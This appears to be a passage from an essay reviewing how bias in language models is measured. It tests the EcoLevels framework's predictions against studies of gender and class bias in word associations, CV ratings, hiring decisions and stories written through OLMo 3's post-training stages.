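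EcoLevels narrows the set of suitable probes, but the researcher still has to choose among those that remain. For example, WinoBias and templates such as "nurse is" both seem to suit the question about linking, but they can lead to different conclusions because they count different results as unbiased.

### The correspondence principle

Psychologists faced a similar problem when people's attitudes failed to predict their behaviour. In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an action well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time. For example, a person's opinion of taking the bus to work next week is a much better guide to whether they will do so than their opinion of environmental protection.

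Applied to language models, the correspondence principle implies that a word-linking score should predict another linking task better than it predicts an interview decision. The interview decision differs in action (selecting someone), target (a person, not a job title) and context (a CV full of other evidence).

Katô and Miyao's experiment supports the principle but suggests that matching levels is not enough. WEAT and pronoun resolution both measure associations, but their scores hardly correlated until the researchers used the WinoBias occupations both in the two tests and to alter the embeddings. Only the content changed, so a researcher who had matched just the level could easily have used the wrong words.

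### When does the bias appear?

Morehouse and colleagues want researchers to treat conflicting results as clues to boundary conditions, the circumstances that determine whether an effect appears. This could improve theories of how training shapes models. A researcher would ask when GPT-4's associations affect what it does, rather than whether GPT-4 is biased.

A possible boundary condition is whether the model compares people. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from a US think tank, describes an experiment in which models chose between a man's CV and a woman's, with qualifications matched across the genders. The models picked the woman more often in a range of professions, but rated men and women more equally when they assessed each CV alone. An audit of single ratings and an audit of pairs would each be accurate for its own task. Another boundary condition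 may be whether the prompt names the stereotype openly.

Researchers have to change one thing at a time to establish a boundary condition, but the conflicting results for name pairing and CV rating come from separate studies. Differences in the models, names, occupations and prompts may all contribute to the conflict. *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* rules out a difference in models because both of its results came from GPT-4, which also wrote equally strong letters for men and women. However, a list of job titles and a cover letter are still very different material, so the boundary could be the act of judging, the extra evidence in the letter or the rating scale.

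A better experiment would keep the model, names and occupations fixed and add evidence gradually, from a bare job title to a full CV. Researchers would also have to state the expected boundary in advance. Otherwise they could attribute any conflict to whichever difference between the studies was convenient.

### Where does sentence completion belong?

Sentence completion is hard to classify because a prompt can either imply a task or state one. The prompt "The nurse said that" only implies a task. The model continues the text, and the researcher treats the next pronoun as evidence of an association. The prompt "You are choosing a new engineer. The best candidate is" states a task, so the next word is a decision. The model predicts a word both times, but the first prompt belongs with probes of associations and the second with probes of task-dependent decisions.

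Many prompts fall between decisions and associations. "The manager hired the engineer because" describes a hiring decision but does not require the model to make one. CrowS-Pairs is also hard to classify. It compares the probabilities of two sentences, much as a template compares the probabilities of two words, but Morehouse and colleagues list CrowS-Pairs under decisions and templates under associations.

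CV rating is similarly hard to classify, at the other boundary between levels. It is a decision, but a recruiter who pastes a CV into a chatbot and asks for a score is also a real user making a realistic request. This ambiguity matters for testing the framework because a researcher can make a prediction about levels hold or fail by moving a probe to another level after seeing the results.

### Do probes at the same level agree more?

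Morehouse and colleagues predict that scores will correlate more strongly within a level than between levels. Lum and colleagues provide the closest thing to a test of this for gender-occupation association. Their three writing tasks all produce naturalistic output, but the rank correlations between them averaged only 0.09, while those between the writing tasks and sentence completion averaged 0.12. The prediction requires the opposite order, but with seven to nine models, the difference is too small to be meaningful.

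*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions in the same eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It studied social class in Chile, where surnames can signal status, using ten surnames linked with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames helped check that models were not simply reacting to unusual names.

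In the association test, each model distributed 100 probability points over outcomes ranked by status, such as the prestige of the university that someone with a given surname attended. In the decision test, it scored fictional candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the name changed between versions of a profile.

Depending on the model, the probability of high status was 6 to 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but the models' decisions hardly changed. In five models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a margin set in advance. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status most strongly, yet its decisions showed almost no difference.

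Across the eight models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.59 to 0.79. This number is less informative than it looks. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the models' decision effects differed from one another by no more than chance would produce, so no probe could have predicted them. The averages are better evidence: a model can have a strong association and not act on it. (Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and try English prompts, but cancelled these checks when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.)

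The study also tests only half of the prediction. It reports no correlation between two association probes or between two kinds of decision, so there is nothing to compare the 0.20 with.

Older studies have a different weakness. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) points out that the well-known findings of weak transfer came from models fine-tuned for each task. Fine-tuning changes the model between the two measurements, which could lower the correlation even if the level made no difference.

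High agreement between probes at the same level would not be conclusive either. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the sexism and racism questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the models' behaviour, but they also shared a format, and scores from the same benchmark tend to cluster whatever they measure. A fair test would need several dozen models and at least two differently built probes at each level, all covering the same occupations.

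### Are associations closest to the workforce?

Morehouse and colleagues also predict that association probes will match workforce statistics more closely than other probes do. This is plausible because a model learns its associations from text that partly reflects who does which job, while developers may later change how it makes decisions or writes for users.

However, "closest" could mean having the highest correlation or the smallest errors. Suppose women hold 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the posts in three occupations, and a model's stories make 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the characters women. The shares in the stories correlate perfectly with those in the workforce, but each is 30 percentage points too high. Another probe might have smaller errors and a lower correlation.

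Association probes correlate with the share of women in each occupation only slightly better than decision probes do, if at all. The gender gaps in *Bias in Bios*, a decision probe, followed that share almost as closely as word vectors did. The two comparisons used different occupations and systems, so the small difference between their correlations is not evidence for EcoLevels' prediction.

Some association probes do badly when judged by distance. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person in either of two occupations. They avoided the WinoBias sentences because the models had probably seen them in training. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that fitted the stereotype for the pronoun's gender, and their choices exaggerated the gender imbalance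 in the US workforce.

*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the text used to train an earlier OLMo model with the model's output. According to Gadhia and colleagues, the study found that the base model amplified the bias in its training text. Instruction training then reduced some of the disparity but preserved the occupational stereotypes. If a model exaggerates patterns in its training text, its occupational associations could differ from the makeup of the workforce even when that text is accurate.

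Gadhia and colleagues compared the workforce with stories written by OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, releases its training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version and 15 occupations. Each prompt gave an occupation, stated whether the person had attended university, and told the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender. This produced 9,600 stories. A second model then identified each character's gender, and was correct for 90.5 per cent of the stories in which the researchers had specified it.

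The stories had a higher share of women than the 2025 US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap grew with each stage of post-training. This fits the expectation that naturalistic output will depart from workforce statistics. But post-training can't fully explain the gap, because the base model already overstated women's share in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. They did not run an association probe, so we don't know whether OLMo 3's associations are closer to the workforce than its stories are.

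### Does post-training make models differ more?

The framework's third prediction is that models will differ most on probes where post-training affects the answers. Developers train on similar web text but choose for themselves which answers to encourage in post-training. Models should therefore differ more in their decisions about applicants than in their associations.

Hiring decisions vary between models. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's tests, some models gave women hardly any of the callbacks and others gave them most. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, even OpenAI's models differed from one another.

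But associations also vary greatly. In the word-assignment tests, scores for linking men with careers covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 with a single wording. Abdullah X found the reverse of the predicted pattern. Models differed greatly in their associations, but their decisions differed no more than expected by chance.

The prediction could still hold despite these results if post-training also affects association probes, which seems likely. *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* describes OpenAI fixing publicised failures one at a time and predicts that it will fix pronoun resolution too. When Abdullah X let models decline to infer status from a surname, four models declined every time, while Gemini 3.6 Flash made an inference for every elite surname and for none of the others. These differences look like effects of post-training. But researchers need independent evidence of what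 post-training changed, because if they infer it from the variation between models, no result could contradict the prediction.

The OLMo 3 study provides that independent evidence because it follows one model through three stages of post-training. The first uses example answers, the second uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the third rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. If the base model makes half of the characters in an occupation women, the published odds ratios imply that the share would rise to 70 per cent after the first stage, 73 after the second and 76 after the third. An occupation that starts at 1 per cent would reach only about 3 per cent after the third, which is why carpenters could remain almost entirely male while women's overall share rose.

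Nearly three quarters of this shift, measured in log odds, occurs at the first stage, where the prompt also changed. The base model received the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write a story, so the change in wording could explain some of the jump. The later versions all had the same prompt, and the differences between them are small compared with their confidence intervals.

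The statistical model also assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation. This means it assumes that stereotypes don't change, so it cannot show by itself that they survived post-training. The evidence for that claim comes from a separate comparison of each occupation's share of women, in which male-dominated jobs still had the lowest shares.

Gadhia and colleagues also found a gap between stories about men and women when the prompt stated the character's gender. Every training stage made stories about men much more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and statistically indistinguishable from zero after the other two. The gap did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. The same training thus affected two versions of one writing task differently, and the three levels are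 too coarse to separate those versions.

A study of one model family cannot test a prediction about variation between families. Researchers could start by giving the four versions of OLMo 3 a word-linking test and a set of CVs to rate, as well as the story prompts. If post-training changed the CV ratings and stories but not the word links, that would support the reasoning behind the prediction. They would then have to repeat the experiment on other open models.

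### Is bias weaker where developers pay most attention?

The remaining prediction is that bias will be weaker for prominent social groups and in consequential domains, presumably because developers concentrate on both.

The best evidence about domains comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who used the same model and the same 32 names in two tasks. When GPT-3.5 rated CVs, the gender gap was at most a fraction of a point out of 100. When it wrote CVs, those for women had about 16 fewer months of work experience than those for men (p = 0.022). They concluded that there were more and larger biases in writing than in rating. This fits the prediction if rating counts as the more consequential task. However, points and months are not comparable, and writing can also be consequential, since a CV that leaves out a year of experience could keep someone from getting a job.

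Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results suggest the opposite, since the preference for men was strongest for better-paid jobs, where an applicant has more to lose. Chilean surnames had tiny effects in four consequential domains, as predicted, but Abdullah X included no trivial domain for comparison.

The results for those surnames are harder to reconcile with the claim about prominent groups. Developers have probably paid much less attention to class in Chile than to gender or to race in the United States, so if the claim were right, the bias should have been stronger. Heavily studied groups also do not always receive equal treatment. In the experiment that VoxDev describes, five models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

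It also matters whether "weaker" means a smaller gap or only less disadvantage for the group that has usually suffered it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, while the later Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01. The later model's gap was larger, even though it no longer disadvantaged Black names. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the slight preference for women and non-White candidates that they found in their own audit. If so, developers' attention can create a gap as well as close one, and prominent groups could end up with larger gaps than obscure ones.

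None of these studies ran a proper test, which would involve ranking groups by prominence (for example, by how often they appear in safety benchmarks) before measuring any bias, and then comparing the same decision across all the groups.

### Objections

Morehouse and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should simply test the use they care about. They reply that people use language models for too many purposes to test each one. This is a good reply for the developer of a general-purpose model, but an employer with one screening tool can test that tool directly. Even for developers, the reply holds only if results from one task carry over to others, and realistic tasks often give conflicting results.

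Another objection is that the levels will become obsolete as models change. An agent that reads applications, ranks them and emails the successful candidates produces both decisions and naturalistic output in a single run, so it does not fit neatly into either level. If the levels stopped being useful, researchers would have to drop the predictions, but they could still choose a probe by naming a construct, naming a task and looking for a match.

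The third objection is that models are not people, so research on human attitudes may not apply to them. Morehouse and colleagues partly agree. They argue that researchers need to translate human constructs before applying them to models, and that social science is most useful when adapted to machine learning instead of borrowed directly. They also point out that many probes of language models began as tests for humans, so their users already face psychology's problems and might as well learn from its attempts to solve them.

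That is a good reason to use the correspondence principle to generate hypotheses. But Ajzen and Fishbein's evidence came from people, who have attitudes and can form intentions, and matching tasks may not improve prediction as much for a model. Katô and Miyao's result suggests that matching can matter a great deal, but it comes from word embeddings that they had deliberately altered. For current chat models, researchers would need to vary in steps how closely two tasks match and check whether the correlation rises as the match gets closer.
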